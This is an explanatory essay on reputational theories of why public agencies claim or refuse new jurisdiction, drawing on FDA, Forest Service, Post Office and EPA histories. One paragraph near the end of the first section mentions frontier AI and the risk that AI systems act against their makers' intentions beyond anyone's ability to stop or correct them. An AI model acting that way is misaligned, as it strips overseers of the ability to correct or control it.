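# Reputational theories of bureaucratic autonomy and an agency's choice of jurisdiction

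## How public agencies come to own a task

Reputational theories of bureaucratic autonomy, developed mainly in political science, explain why public agencies seek some tasks and avoid others. They assume that an agency guards its organizational reputation, meaning the beliefs its audiences hold about its capacities, intentions, history and mission. These audiences include legislators, courts, the press and the firms it regulates. An agency they think well of can gain bureaucratic autonomy, which means that it acts on its own preferences and politicians defer to it even when they would have preferred something else. Much of the interest of these theories lies in what happens when a new problem appears that no agency is yet responsible for.

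### Where jurisdiction comes from

An agency is a government body below the level of elected office that carries out or enforces policy, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) or the Forest Service. The Congressional Research Service notes in its *Administrative Law Primer* that Congress has never provided a single legal definition, so the word covers different bodies under different laws. Estimates from 2012 quoted in Open Casebook, an online law textbook, put the number of federal executive agencies between about 250 and about 400, depending on what one counts.

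An agency's jurisdiction is the set of tasks, products or risks over which it has or claims authority. In the United States, where the best-known studies of the subject are set, that authority comes from Congress, which creates agencies, sets their functions and funds them. The Congressional Research Service's *Organizing Executive Branch Agencies* (2025) quotes the Supreme Court's statement, in a 2022 case involving the Department of Labor, that agencies "possess only the authority that Congress has provided."

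It is often hard to tell what Congress has provided, because statutes outlive the conditions their drafters had in mind. The law professors Freeman and Spence (2014), in *Old Statutes, New Problems*, call this a problem of "fit". For some fifty years Congress rebuffed requests from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to modernize its governing law. The commission had to apply the old text to modern radio, television and cable, and a federal appeals court often overruled it. The FDA had to work out what a ban on food additives that "induce cancer" required after later science found at least a minimal cancer risk in many popular additives. Congress rewrote communications law in 1996, but AEI's *Congress Takes Up an Old Problem*, an account of a hearing held thirty years later, lists artificial intelligence among the challenges that the lawmakers of 1996 could scarcely have imagined.

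An agency can gain a task through a new statute, through an order from the President, or by rereading the law it already has.

Officials can campaign for the statutes that give their agencies new tasks. In *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter describes how Harvey Wiley, chief of the Agriculture Department's Chemistry Bureau, pressed for a national food and drug law for twenty years. Wiley lectured around the country, sent Congress large amounts of data and brought together more than a hundred supporting organizations. He and his colleagues then wrote the act that Congress passed in 1906, which is the origin of the FDA's present powers.

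Presidents have limited power to assign tasks to agencies. According to the Congressional Research Service, a President can delegate powers that Congress has vested in the presidency, and any later President can revoke the delegation. Presidents have sometimes delegated their emergency economic powers to the Treasury. But the Justice Department itself holds that a President may not move a bureau's statutory duties to another department without an act of Congress. Richard Nixon could create the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) by a reorganization plan in 1970 only because a statute then allowed it, and that authority has since expired.

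An agency has the most say over its tasks when it reinterprets existing law, and EPA's handling of greenhouse gases shows how much its interpretations can differ. The agency at first refused to decide whether greenhouse gases from new vehicles endanger the public. According to the timeline kept by the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, the Supreme Court rejected that refusal in 2007, and in December 2009 EPA issued its Endangerment Finding, a formal conclusion that six greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. EPA then set vehicle standards. In February 2026, it reinterpreted the section of the Clean Air Act on which it had based the finding, and withdrew both the finding and the standards. Its main ground, according to its fact sheet *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026), was that the act never authorized it to set vehicle standards to address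 global climate change.

### Responses to a task that nobody owns

When a risk appears that no statute clearly assigns, an agency can respond in five broad ways. It can claim the task by stating publicly that its existing legal authority covers the risk, which is known as a jurisdictional claim. It can share the task by agreeing with another body on who does what. It can hedge by taking a limited step, such as a study, voluntary guidance or a claim to one part of the problem, while leaving its wider responsibility open. It can stay silent. Or it can decline, and tell its audiences that the task lies outside its authority or belongs to somebody else.

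Agencies move between these responses over time and often combine them. Freeman and Spence studied how EPA dealt with climate change and how the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission dealt with changing electricity markets, both under old statutes. They found that agencies watch what their political overseers want and what the courts might strike down, rather than simply "go for broke". The regulators sometimes expanded their jurisdiction, and sometimes deliberately shrank it or went forward a step at a time.

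How much choice an agency has depends on the wording of its statute. It cannot lawfully decline a task that Congress has ordered it to do. In 1973, a federal court stopped the Nixon administration's effort to wind down the Office of Economic Opportunity, whose grant programs Congress had required and funded. An agency also cannot claim a task that Congress has plainly kept from it. Presidential instructions narrow its options further, since the President appoints and supervises the people who run executive agencies. An agency has a real choice where its statute permits action without requiring it, or can be read in more than one way.

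Even then, the options carry unequal legal risks. An agency that claims a task may be sued by those who would have to obey it, and the Supreme Court has made such suits easier to win. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), it announced the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authorization from Congress before it decides matters of great economic or political weight. In *Loper Bright* (2024), it ended Chevron deference, the practice by which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. AEI gives the example of net neutrality, the rule that broadband companies must treat all traffic alike. The FCC had reversed itself on net neutrality more than once, and it now cannot make such a rule without explicit direction from Congress.

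Inaction is safer because the Supreme Court held in 1985 that a decision not to enforce the law is generally for the agency alone. An agency that says nothing about a new technology will therefore seldom have to defend its silence in court. This protection is incomplete. In 2007 the Court rejected EPA's reasons for declining to regulate greenhouse gases from new vehicles. Explicitly disclaiming authority can also have lasting effects. Twenty-four states have sued over EPA's 2026 rescission of its greenhouse gas endangerment finding, and the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program points out that if the courts accept EPA's reading of the Clean Air Act, future administrations will not be able to regulate greenhouse gases under it. The relative legal safety of inaction makes an agency's motives harder to infer from its behavior, since it may keep quiet to protect its reputation or merely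 because its lawyers have advised it to.

### Why some agencies fight for work and others refuse it

In 1905 Gifford Pinchot, chief forester in the Agriculture Department, took the national forest reserves from the Interior Department. Joseph Cannon, Speaker of the House and arguably the most powerful politician in the country, had denounced the transfer two years earlier and called Pinchot's bureau a "cheat and a fraud". According to Carpenter, Pinchot bypassed Cannon by publicizing the bureau's work until much of the press believed that nobody else in government had comparable expertise, and by building a coalition that ranged from the Sierra Club and the General Federation of Women's Clubs to western ranchers' organizations. Once in control, he charged loggers, miners and ranchers fees that Congress had not contemplated in the 1905 act.

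The Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railroad regulator, instead tried to give up a task. Congress told it in 1920 to draw up a national plan for merging the railroads. The commission began work that May but did not adopt a plan until 1929. In 1926, 1927 and 1928 it asked Congress to take the job away.

Money does not reliably overcome this reluctance. The political scientist James Q. Wilson collected examples in *Bureaucracy* (1989), several of which the policy consultant davekasten (a pseudonym) retells in a review of the book. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) did not want funds for narcotics cases, because agents could not "solve" drug trafficking as they could a kidnapping. The Agriculture Department, which had fought hard for the forests, later tried to give away the food stamp program, which made up two-thirds of its budget. The Social Security Administration could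 not avoid taking on disability benefits, but it handled the change badly. Its staff, who had been proud of getting pension checks out on time, now had to judge whether applicants were truly disabled. They missed deadlines, and morale collapsed.

Political scientists and lawyers have several explanations for this pattern that don't involve reputation. One is that officials seek tasks that bring larger budgets. Another is that they protect their agency's turf and independence, taking work that secures them and refusing work that would expose the agency to rivals or overseers. A third is that agencies take up and drop tasks as Presidents and legislators direct. The last is that an agency extends its jurisdiction as far as its statute and the courts allow.

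None of these explanations covers all the cases. The budget explanation clearly fits food stamps poorly. The turf explanation does better, and The Regulatory Review's *Bureaucratic Breakdown* (2012) summarizes Wilson as making turf part of an agency executive's role, along with building political support and securing resources. Yet Wilson did not think that officials always try to enlarge their jurisdiction, according to Law & Liberty's *When They're Too Good at Their Job*, an essay on the twenty-fifth anniversary of his book. In his account, they also respond to their agency's culture, their peers and several political masters at once. Political orders matter, but agencies can resist them. Roberts (2009), in *How Security Agencies Control Change*, found that the FBI declined to remake itself as a counterterrorism agency to the degree that politicians requested, out of concern for its longer-term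 responsibilities.

A single decision can also fit several explanations, which makes them hard to test. EPA's 2026 retreat began with an executive order the President signed on the first day of his term. The agency justified the retreat by the text of the statute and recent Supreme Court rulings. It separately argued that its vehicle rules were futile because they had not materially affected global climate change and could not do so. An agency worried about owning a problem it could not solve might have said much the same. But the President and the agency's lawyers both supported the retreat, so the decision gives little evidence for or against a reputational explanation.

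### Two reputational answers

Carpenter developed his answer by comparing three departments, the Post Office, Agriculture and Interior, between 1862 and 1928. He drew on more than fifty thousand pages of primary documents and data on more than seven thousand civil servants. Interior remained weak even though it looked the best placed of the three, with control of vast public lands and Civil War pensions that gave it beneficiaries in every state. The other two kept adding programs. The Post Office, for example, added rural delivery, savings banks and a parcel service. Carpenter attributes the difference to reputations "grounded in actual organizational capacity" and to ties with many different kinds of groups, which together led politicians to give way. *Reputation and Power*, his later study of the FDA, treats the agency's reputation as both the main source of its power and a constraint on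 it.

Reputational theories imply that an agency seeks a task because it expects to look competent at it, which one can call claiming from strength. Pinchot's campaign fits this account well. So does the Interstate Commerce Commission's attempt to escape railroad planning, since the commission lacked the analytic talent that the work required.

Moshe Maor, a political scientist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, studied when regulators announce that they already have legal authority over a novel technology. In *Organizational reputation and jurisdictional claims* (2010), he argues that a regulator is most likely to do so when its reputation is at stake, for instance because a rival regulator is moving in. The agency seeks the task because leaving it alone would damage its reputation. Maor examined the FDA's claims over gene therapy, complex laboratory-developed diagnostic tests, human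 tissue transplants and human cloning.

For a capable agency under pressure to act, the two versions lead to the same prediction. Their predictions differ when an agency lacks the skill for a task but would be blamed for ignoring it. Such an agency should avoid the task if agencies claim tasks from strength, but should claim it if they act under threat. Some of the disagreement may come from the different kinds of act each author studied. Pinchot and Wiley spent years persuading Congress to grant new powers, whereas a regulator that announces a power it believes it already holds doesn't need a vote in Congress, and can respond to a scare before it has built up much expertise.

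Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, presents agencies with this kind of awkward choice. One danger people attribute to it is loss of control, the risk that AI systems act against their makers' intentions and nobody can stop or correct them. People disagree about who should own that risk because older statutes did not foresee it, the possible harms fall under several agencies' jurisdictions, and none of those agencies has shown that it can prevent them. davekasten lists preparing for superintelligent programs among the jobs that existing agencies might resist taking on even with an unlimited budget, and suggests that it may be better to set up a new agency that wants the work.

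## Organizational reputation and how it changes what agencies do

Most research on organizational reputation takes its definition from Carpenter's *Reputation and Power* (2010), which describes audiences' beliefs as "symbolic" and "embedded in a network of multiple audiences". Maor (2016), in *Missing Areas in the Bureaucratic Reputation Framework*, reports that scholars do not dispute this wording. Carpenter and Krause (2012), in *Reputation and Public Administration*, define the term in almost the same way.

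Because a reputation consists of beliefs, it can be better or worse than the agency's record. The beliefs are symbolic in that people tend to hold them as a few vivid images, such as a heroic scientist or a deadly drug, and seldom as statistics. Audiences also learn about an agency from one another. A senator may read a newspaper article about it by a reporter who has spoken to a professor. In *Taking Stock*, a later survey of the field, Maor treats the press both as an audience with its own opinions and as the channel through which other audiences learn what an agency has done. An agency that tells doctors one thing and drug companies another therefore risks each hearing what it told the other.

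Carpenter's book also defines reputation more narrowly, as beliefs about an organization's "unique or separable capacities, roles, and obligations". Under that definition, a belief that an agency does its work competently would hardly count if several others do the same work just as well. The difference matters mostly when agencies compete for a task. The broader definition is enough for studying how an agency treats the work it already has.

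An agency's reputation can include fear as well as popularity. Carpenter describes the FDA as having a warm public image as a protector of patients and a name for scientific accuracy, but also a fiercer image as a police officer, which its officials often project to drug companies and physicians. He attributes much of the agency's power to the combination of praise and fear.

### The four dimensions, with the FDA as the example

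Carpenter divides reputation into four dimensions, and an agency can do well on one and badly on another. The FDA's history has examples of all four. A former employee of its drug center retells many of them in a review of Carpenter's book for the magazine Asterisk.

Performative reputation concerns whether the agency gets its job done. For the FDA, this means keeping dangerous drugs off the market and approving useful ones in reasonable time. In 1937 a poisonous medicine called elixir sulfanilamide killed more than a hundred people, and the agency went to great lengths to recover the rest of it from shops and medicine cabinets. Later critics complained of a "drug lag", meaning that new medicines reached Europe before they reached the United States. According to Asterisk, the lag has since disappeared, and the FDA has in recent years reviewed drugs faster than any other regulator.

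Technical reputation concerns whether an agency has the skill its task requires, regardless of its results. The FDA earned its technical reputation largely by setting standards of evidence for the drug industry. It defined the phases of clinical trials, spread the use of randomized controlled trials and made pharmacology integral to drug development. A regulator with a strong technical reputation can survive some bad outcomes, because experts may accept that a sound review can still miss a rare side effect.

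Moral reputation concerns whether the agency is honest and protects the people it serves. In the early 1960s Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, declined to approve thalidomide, which caused many birth defects in other countries, and President Kennedy gave her a medal for it. Two decades later, cancer and AIDS patients demanded faster access to experimental medicines. To them, an agency meant to protect patients was denying dying people their only hope. Carpenter judges that this threat to the FDA's moral reputation changed its behavior far more than the complaints about drug lag did.

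Procedural reputation concerns whether the agency follows accepted rules, whatever it decides. In 1982 the biotechnology company Genentech submitted a product without first asking whether the FDA would accept the outcomes its trial had measured, and was surprised when the FDA rejected it. The FDA now routinely meets with companies to explain what it expects, and it publishes detailed descriptions of the evidence it wants. These steps make the approval process more predictable, even for firms whose products are rejected.

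Improving one of these dimensions can damage another. In 1992 the FDA, short of money and under pressure to work faster, began charging companies a fee for each new drug application and used the money to pay for reviewers. This improved its performative reputation but somewhat damaged its moral reputation, because the fees made people suspect that the agency was beholden to the industry. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) studied 843 applications submitted between 1977 and 2000. They found that reviews became 3.3 months shorter for every 100 additional FDA staff, and concluded that the amount of funding mattered much more than its source. Critics still raise the suspicion more than thirty years after the fees began, despite this evidence.

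One decision can also please one audience and upset another. In 2016 Janet Woodcock, the director of the FDA's drug center, overruled her staff and approved Exondys, a treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, despite limited evidence that it worked. Such an approval shows patients' families that the agency is on their side, but it also gives scientists reason to doubt the agency's standards. People who care about procedure can also question the purpose of the staff review, and the FDA could not have satisfied all three groups whatever it decided.

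An agency therefore has to choose which dimension to stress and to whom, and Maor calls this prioritizing. The choice seems to depend partly on the kind of work an agency does. Maor cites a 2020 study by Dovilė Rimkutė, a political scientist at Leiden University, that covered all the European Union's agencies. It found that regulators emphasized their technical, procedural and moral reputations more than agencies without regulatory tasks did. It is less clear how strongly audiences trade the dimensions off against each other. For example, Maor asks whether people who learn that an agency is very effective at deporting illegal immigrants think less of its morals, and he considers this an open question that the field has neglected.

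### Reputation compared with legitimacy, blame and quality

Legitimacy is the belief that an organization's actions are proper by the standards of its society. It depends mostly on whether an agency meets the expectations people have of any public body, whereas reputation also distinguishes the agency from other bodies. For example, two tax offices can be equally legitimate even if one is known for efficiency and the other for losing letters. Legitimacy and reputation overlap most in procedural reputation, because an agency that breaks accepted rules puts both at risk.

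Blame avoidance, an idea political scientists associate especially with Christopher Hood, is what officials do to escape responsibility when something goes wrong. They may deny the problem, admit it but blame somebody else, or keep quiet. An agency that cares about its reputation does all of this, but it also seeks credit and may accept one kind of blame to avoid another. Gilad, Maor and Ben-Nun Bloom, whose results Maor summarizes, studied how Israel's banking regulator answered public criticism between 1996 and 2012. When critics said it regulated too little, it tended to acknowledge the problem and mostly shifted the blame to others, but it tended to deny charges that it regulated too much.

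An agency that wants a good reputation may take on a new task that carries some risk of blame if the task could also bring it credit. If it wanted only to avoid blame, it would turn down almost any risky new task that it could safely leave to others.

Economists often treat reputation as a single signal of quality. Outsiders cannot observe an official's competence directly, so they estimate it from what they see and update that estimate over time. The Cicero Institute's *Squawking & Capture* describes one such model, the economist Clare Leaver's "minimal squawk" hypothesis, in which officials concerned about their careers may distort their decisions to avoid public criticism.

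Carpenter and Krause do not think a single signal is enough. An agency's many audiences judge it by different standards, so no single score can describe what they all think. Audiences also see the agency "through a glass but dimly", in a phrase of Carpenter and Krause's that Maor quotes. They respond to an image that leaves them unsure about the agency's results, staff, values and even the legality of what it does. The FDA's history supports the objection. In Carpenter's account, the agency changed more for AIDS patients than for the economists and companies who complained about delay. If it had cared about only one score, it should have responded in the same way to equally damaging criticisms. Still, a simple model makes more definite predictions, whereas four dimensions and many audiences make it harder to say in advance what an agency will do.

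### Why some mistakes matter more than others

Carpenter and Krause draw several regularities from earlier research, some of which bear directly on whether an agency would want a new task. One is that audiences see a single body where there are many. The FDA has separate centers for drugs, vaccines, medical devices and other products, but most people have an opinion of "the FDA" as a whole. During the COVID-19 pandemic the agency made early missteps over tests, and its vaccine center then helped bring safe and effective vaccines into use in record time. Asterisk calls the vaccines a triumph, but says the agency then suffered one of the sharpest reputational declines in its history because opinion on the vaccines became politically polarized. That complicates any theory in which agencies manage their own reputations, because the FDA could do little about the polarization.

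Audiences may also judge the whole agency by its worst outcome. In 2004 the FDA was slow to act on mounting evidence that Vioxx, a best-selling painkiller, caused heart attacks and strokes. The share of Americans who said the agency did a good or excellent job of ensuring that drugs were safe and effective fell from 61% in 2000 to 36% in 2006. Vioxx was one of many drugs on the market, and the FDA's work on the others had presumably not worsened that much. The drop may have other causes too, since two polls cannot isolate the effect of one scandal.

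Agencies also treat some decisions as irreversible even when they have the legal power to undo them. The FDA, for example, can withdraw a drug that turns out to be unsafe, but Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues (2004) argue in *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?* that nothing it does will then repair the damage to its reputation. A quick recall may even worsen the damage, because it amounts to an admission of error.

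Suppose a drug has a probability *p* of being unsafe, and approving an unsafe drug does damage *D* to the agency's reputation. The expected damage from approval is then *pD*. If a recall could repair a share *r* of the damage, the expected damage would fall to *p*(1 − *r*)*D*. The argument is that *r* is about zero, and possibly negative, so the agency can lower the expected damage only by reducing *p*, which means waiting for more evidence before it approves.

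Carpenter and colleagues treat drug review as a decision about when to stop waiting for more information. That information is worth most when an application has just arrived, so the chance of approval is close to zero then. The chance rises as reviewers learn more, but eventually falls again because the applications still pending after a long time include many that will never meet the standard. Waiting also exposes the agency to pressure from patients who want the drug, which is strongest when no treatment exists. After the FDA approved AZT, the first AIDS drug, in 1987, political pressure for further AIDS drugs waned considerably, and the agency did not approve the next ones as quickly until 1992, although they were arguably better.

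Together these regularities give an agency reasons to be wary of a new task. If it fails at the task, people will also think less of its existing work, and handing the task back won't undo the harm. But these reasons don't imply that an agency will always refuse. The history of AIDS drugs shows that a well-organized audience can also punish an agency for delay, and an audience might do the same when an agency leaves a new problem alone.

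### Measured effects on agencies' work

Researchers have measured the effects of reputation mostly by looking at how fast agencies act and how much they produce. In a 2002 study of drug reviews, Carpenter found that the FDA reviewed drugs faster when they treated diseases that had received more media coverage. This fits the idea that publicity makes delay more damaging to an agency. The pattern could also arise because newspapers write about serious diseases, which the FDA would prioritize anyway.

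In their 2004 study, Carpenter and colleagues more directly tested competing explanations for why large companies got their drugs approved faster. They analyzed 766 drugs submitted to the FDA between 1979 and 2000, including drugs it had not approved, which academic studies had usually left out. Up to 70% of the large companies' advantage came from the FDA's greater familiarity with them from earlier applications and its faster handling of the first drugs for a disease. Familiarity alone accounted for 30% to 55%. The researchers also examined lobbying budgets and found no consistent support for the view that large companies used political clout.

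These results weaken the popular theory that the industry had captured its regulator. They support a reputational theory less directly, because the study did not measure the FDA's reputation, and even a regulator with no interest in its public image would find it easier to judge a company it knew well. The finding on staff numbers also suggests that a change in review times that looks like a response to the press may come from a change in the budget. A review of research on outside influences on FDA decisions, by Robin Forrest of the London School of Economics and colleagues, found that such influence is complex to measure, according to RAPS (2026), a professional society for regulatory specialists.

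A study of the FDA's warning letters, which the agency sends to companies it believes are breaking the law, comes closer to the theory. *The Effect of Salient Reputational Threats on the Pace of FDA Enforcement* (Maor and Sulitzeanu-Kenan 2013) measured how long two enforcement divisions in the drug center took to decide on these letters. Nearly all the criticism of these divisions was that they enforced the law too little, which cast doubt on the FDA's core image as a protector of consumers. The agency decided faster when coverage of its consumer protection work became more critical, and more slowly when coverage became more favorable. The effect appeared only when the press was paying relatively close attention to the agency.

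That last condition makes the finding more convincing, because criticism that few people read should pose little threat. One alternative explanation is that a drug scandal produces both hostile articles and unusually clear violations, which take less time to write up. But this doesn't explain as well why slower decisions followed favorable coverage.

An agency's response to criticism can depend on how much it is already doing. Maor and Sulitzeanu-Kenan (2016), in *Responsive Change*, studied the work against welfare fraud of the Australian government's main agency for delivering social services. When one of the agency's outputs was below average, negative coverage led to an increase the following year. Negative coverage had no such effect when the output was about average, and tended to be followed by a decrease when it was above average. If the agency was criticized while its outputs were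 generally high, it was likely to put its effort into other things, such as public relations and consultations with interested groups.

The agency may have used criticism to identify where it was weak, and moved effort there from work that already looked good. But unusually high or low figures tend to move back toward the average regardless of press coverage, so the result depends on showing that outputs changed more after bad coverage than they would have without it.

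Reputational threats may affect the content of an agency's work as well as its quantity. In *Organizational reputation and risk regulation*, Rimkutė compared scientific risk assessments by the EU's European Food Safety Authority with those of ANSES, the French agency for food, environmental and occupational health. Their assessments had differed on issues that divided opinion within the EU, and she used reputational threats to explain the difference. Scientific advice is a hard case for the theory because one might expect the evidence to determine it. However, a comparison of two agencies cannot rule out many other explanations, including differences in their legal duties and in the governments they answer to.

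Agencies can also react to threats in ways that make them worse at their jobs. Boon and his co-authors studied 34 US agencies over 13 years and found that agencies became more rigid when their reputations declined, and also when their reputations fluctuated a lot, even if the overall direction was neutral or positive. The researchers advise managers to resist centralizing control and formalizing procedures in uncertain times. An agency that has recently had bad press may therefore struggle to learn an unfamiliar task, even if it is eager to be seen taking action.

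Most of this research measures threats to an agency's reputation as they appear in the media, rather than the reputation itself. Maor acknowledged this weakness in 2016. Newspaper articles are only a rough guide to what a congressional committee or a panel of toxicologists thinks of an agency. Some critics, whose work Maor discusses in his later survey, add that the media's own logic may partly determine how agencies rank their audiences' expectations. Maor replies that agencies demonstrably vary their responses according to the strength of their reputation in each area of their work and the specific allegations against them. That is a good answer to the suggestion that agencies merely follow the news, but it does not show that counts of articles measure what audiences believe about an agency.

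Surveys measure beliefs more directly. Maor reports that Lee and Van Ryzin (2019, 2020) worked on standardized measures of the reputations of US federal agencies, including their reputations among citizens, and Overman, Busuioc and Wood (2020) did similar work on EU regulators. For *Trust in the Food and Drug Administration*, Carpenter, Feldman and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,021 people in the United States and gave each a score for trust in the FDA. Experiments can also show causes. *Managing bureaucratic reputation in the face of crises* presented US adults with invented scenarios and found that the way an agency communicates in a crisis influences citizens' reactions. But citizens are only one audience, and for many decisions they matter less than legislators or experts. To test whether reputation drives behavior, researchers would need to repeat such surveys over many years and compare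 the scores with what the agencies did next.

### Can the theory be wrong?

A common worry about reputational explanations is that they can account for anything. One can say the FDA approved a drug quickly because it feared patients' anger, or slowly because it feared another thalidomide. An agency's decision to answer or ignore its critics can likewise be explained as defending its reputation. Because reputation has four dimensions and agencies have many audiences, a researcher who already knows what happened can nearly always find a belief about the agency that it might have been protecting.

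The FDA's AIDS-era reforms show that the worry is justified. The agency gave access to experimental drugs to patients who had no alternatives, and began to approve some drugs on fewer trials. According to Asterisk, many histories say that activists forced these changes on the agency. Carpenter describes the same reforms as the agency responding tactfully to its audiences while preserving its principles and its power. Both accounts fit the fact that the rules changed. To choose between them, we would need to know what the agency would have done without the protests, or find a principle that it kept when abandoning it would have been easier.

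Maor thinks Carpenter puts too much weight on outside threats and too little on how an agency interprets them in light of what it believes it is known for. Maor's view is probably more realistic, since two agencies can read the same hostile article very differently. But it also gives researchers one more assumption they can adjust afterward to fit what the agency did, unless they have evidence of the agency's self-image from before the threat appeared.

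Carpenter's advice for explaining a regulator's behavior is to "look at the audience, and look at the threats". Defenders of the theory can reply that a researcher who does this before looking at the behavior gets predictions that can turn out to be wrong. The study of warning letters is the best example. It identified consumer protection as the image at stake and found that nearly all the criticism was that the FDA enforced too little. Harsher coverage should therefore have produced faster letters. If the letters had come more slowly, or if even the loudest press criticism had made no difference, that would have been evidence against the theory.

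The reply works for particular hypotheses of this kind, but less well for the theory as a whole. In the Australian study, "responsive change" covers an increase, no effect and a decrease, depending on where an output stood beforehand. The pattern is plausible, but it would be much stronger evidence if someone predicted it for another agency and then found it. Until there are more such tests, it seems fair to treat reputation as a source of good hypotheses, some of which have passed a real test, and to distrust it as an explanation of a single decision whose outcome is already known.

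These studies show that reputation changes how agencies carry out tasks they already have, but not that it determines which new tasks they take on. The FDA already had the power to send warning letters, and the press affected only how quickly it decided to use that power. Agencies make such decisions often enough for researchers to count them, but they rarely decide whether to claim a new technology, and the circumstances seldom repeat. Research on that choice therefore has to rely mainly on case histories, where it is easiest to fit a motive to a known result. A convincing argument that reputation drove the choice would need evidence, from before the agency decided, of which audience it was worried about and what it expected that audience to blame it for.

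## Bureaucratic autonomy: how reputation becomes freedom to choose tasks

Carpenter's 2001 book explains how a good reputation can give an agency some choice over its tasks. It defines an agency as autonomous when the agency has its own preferences and keeps acting on them in ways that elected politicians, organized interests and courts will not check or reverse. An autonomous agency doesn't need final legal authority. Congress could legally have overruled Pinchot's forest fees, but according to Carpenter it could do little in practice to stop them.

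### Autonomy and discretion

Discretion is the leeway a statute gives an agency. A law might tell a regulator to keep food safe and let it decide how much of a chemical is too much. The legislature still sets the terms of the job and can narrow them later. Caughey, Chatfield and Cohon, in *Defining, Mapping, and Measuring Bureaucratic Autonomy*, quote Carpenter's remark that discretion is "only a bare tendril of autonomy". An autonomous agency can influence the terms themselves. It may draft the bill, find the votes for it, or change what legislators want.

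Politicians usually give a new task to an agency that already exists, with staff, supporters and opinions about what it should do next. Carpenter (2001), in *The Political Foundations of Bureaucratic Autonomy*, cites a count of the laws in which Congress delegated authority between 1947 and 1992. Existing agencies received 79% of these delegations and new agencies 21%. Many formal models of government instead treat politicians as employers who design a job and then create an agency to do it.

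An agency's discretion is set out in its statute, but its autonomy is harder to observe. If an agency never clashes with Congress, it may be obeying orders, or Congress may have stopped trying to give it orders. The best evidence of autonomy therefore comes from cases where politicians initially opposed what the agency wanted.

### How officials earn deference

Carpenter argues that an agency needs three things to have this kind of freedom. It must have preferences that differ from those of politicians and interest groups, since otherwise nobody is deferring to it. It needs capacity, meaning people who can analyze a problem, devise a program and run it well. It also needs political legitimacy, which he describes as a reputation for providing something unavailable elsewhere, rooted in many independent networks of supporters.

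The variety of supporters matters because politicians can control a narrow group more easily. An agency supported only by wheat farmers depends on the politicians who represent them. If its supporters include doctors, merchants and women's clubs from both parties, no party leader can get them all to withdraw their support, and a legislator who attacks the agency will offend somebody in almost every district.

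Civil service reform alone did not create these conditions. The Pendleton Act of 1883 began to replace party patronage with merit hiring, but agencies that escaped patronage still had to deal with political appointees, courts and detailed statutes. Carpenter gives more weight to bureau chiefs and other mid-level officials, who often hired through their own professional networks. The policy journal American Affairs describes how agencies built a professional identity with uniforms, technical journals and ties to learned societies, and recruited staff who were elite even by international standards.

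These officials tended to begin with a small experiment, which gave Congress little reason to intervene and gave some communities a service they would miss if it ended. They then used their early results to win over journalists, professional bodies and reform groups. As support spread, politicians who had been indifferent or hostile found it easier to expand the program than to fight it, and they often left the details to the agency. A success also made the agency's next request more credible. By the end of the 1920s, several experiments that had looked unlikely to survive at the turn of the century were established policy.

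### Three departments compared

In the 1880s the Post Office looked like a poor candidate for new work. It had more patronage jobs than all other departments combined and ran million-dollar deficits every year, according to an economic history by the Richmond Fed. When postal officials proposed new services in the early 1890s, Congress resisted, citing the deficit. The officials reduced the deficit while strengthening their ties to the press, farm groups, businesses and moral reformers.

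The Post Office Department eventually won all three services it wanted. Rural free delivery brought mail to farm families who had previously collected it from a village post office. Postal savings banks followed in 1910. The department had argued for them by pointing to the panic of 1907 and European immigrants' distrust of private banks, and by presenting saving as a virtue the working class should learn. Bankers' associations tried to limit the department's discretion, but a coalition of welfare advocates, journalists and farmers defeated them. In the parcel post law of 1912, Congress gave the postmaster general unprecedented authority over prices, and by 1913 the department was taking business from private companies that had once had the market to themselves.

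The Department of Agriculture relied more on expertise and publicity. Pinchot's bureau mailed out more than nine million circulars a year. One politician complained that Congress usually found out what people wanted and then legislated, while Pinchot did the reverse. Harvey Wiley's coalition for the 1906 food and drug law included the American Medical Association, the Grange (a farmers' organization) and the Women's Christian Temperance Union. After the law passed, these groups kept defending Wiley's bureau against attempts to restrict its work. Legal Planet's *Is Bureaucratic Leadership an Oxymoron?*, a summary of Carpenter's findings for environmental lawyers, adds the example of the agricultural extension service, which taught farmers improved methods. The service grew out of demonstrations on Texas farms in 1903, and Congress made it a national system in 1914.

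The Interior Department's Reclamation Service began with far more formal freedom. The Reclamation Act of 1902 gave Interior more than $100 million to spend at its discretion on developing the arid West. The money came from sales of public land, so the service did not have to ask Congress for it each year. About a decade later, the service had squandered its funds, and Congress required outside review of all its projects and took tight control of its spending.

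Carpenter attributes the difference between the departments to reputation because some other obvious explanations fit poorly. Agriculture succeeded even though it was among the smallest departments. Its scientists might explain its success, but the Post Office also succeeded with few scientific credentials. Interior had strong roots in the West and in rural communities, which should have helped it with the same farm interests that supported the other two.

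The Post Office's history suggests that an agency may have to repair its existing work before politicians trust it with more. The Agriculture Department's history suggests that supporters are most useful when they have little in common besides their support. The Reclamation Service and the Interstate Commerce Commission are awkward cases for the theory. Interior received a large new task, the Reclamation Service, without the reputation that the theory treats as so important. In 1913 Congress ordered the commission to study the assets and debts of the railroads, and expected the work to take ten years. In 1920, with that work still unfinished, Congress added the merger plan that the commission later tried to escape. Even the crudest estimates from the 1913 study were not available until 1933.

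Legislators evidently give tasks to agencies that are bad at them. Reputation seems to explain which agencies get the tasks they ask for, and which keep their freedom afterward, better than it explains which agencies get tasks at all.

Carpenter also compares only three departments, and he holds that strong reputations reflected real ability, which makes the effects of the two hard to separate. Politicians who cared nothing for an agency's reputation might still give it more work because it was good at its job. Better measures of ability would help. The law professor Nicholas Bednar used more than 190 million personnel records to estimate yearly capacity scores for 261 federal agencies from 1998 to 2021. Researchers could use such scores to find agencies whose reputation is much better or worse than their capacity, and see whether politicians respond to reputation or capacity.

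### Thalidomide and the power of the FDA

In *Reputation and Power*, Carpenter applies the argument to a regulator that can stop companies from selling their products. The FDA's most famous success came from delaying approval of thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The American company Merrell applied to sell it in September 1960. At the time, a new drug could go on sale unless the FDA objected within sixty days. Frances Kelsey, who had recently joined the agency, thought the evidence of safety inadequate and kept asking for more while the company pressed for approval. In late 1961, doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects.

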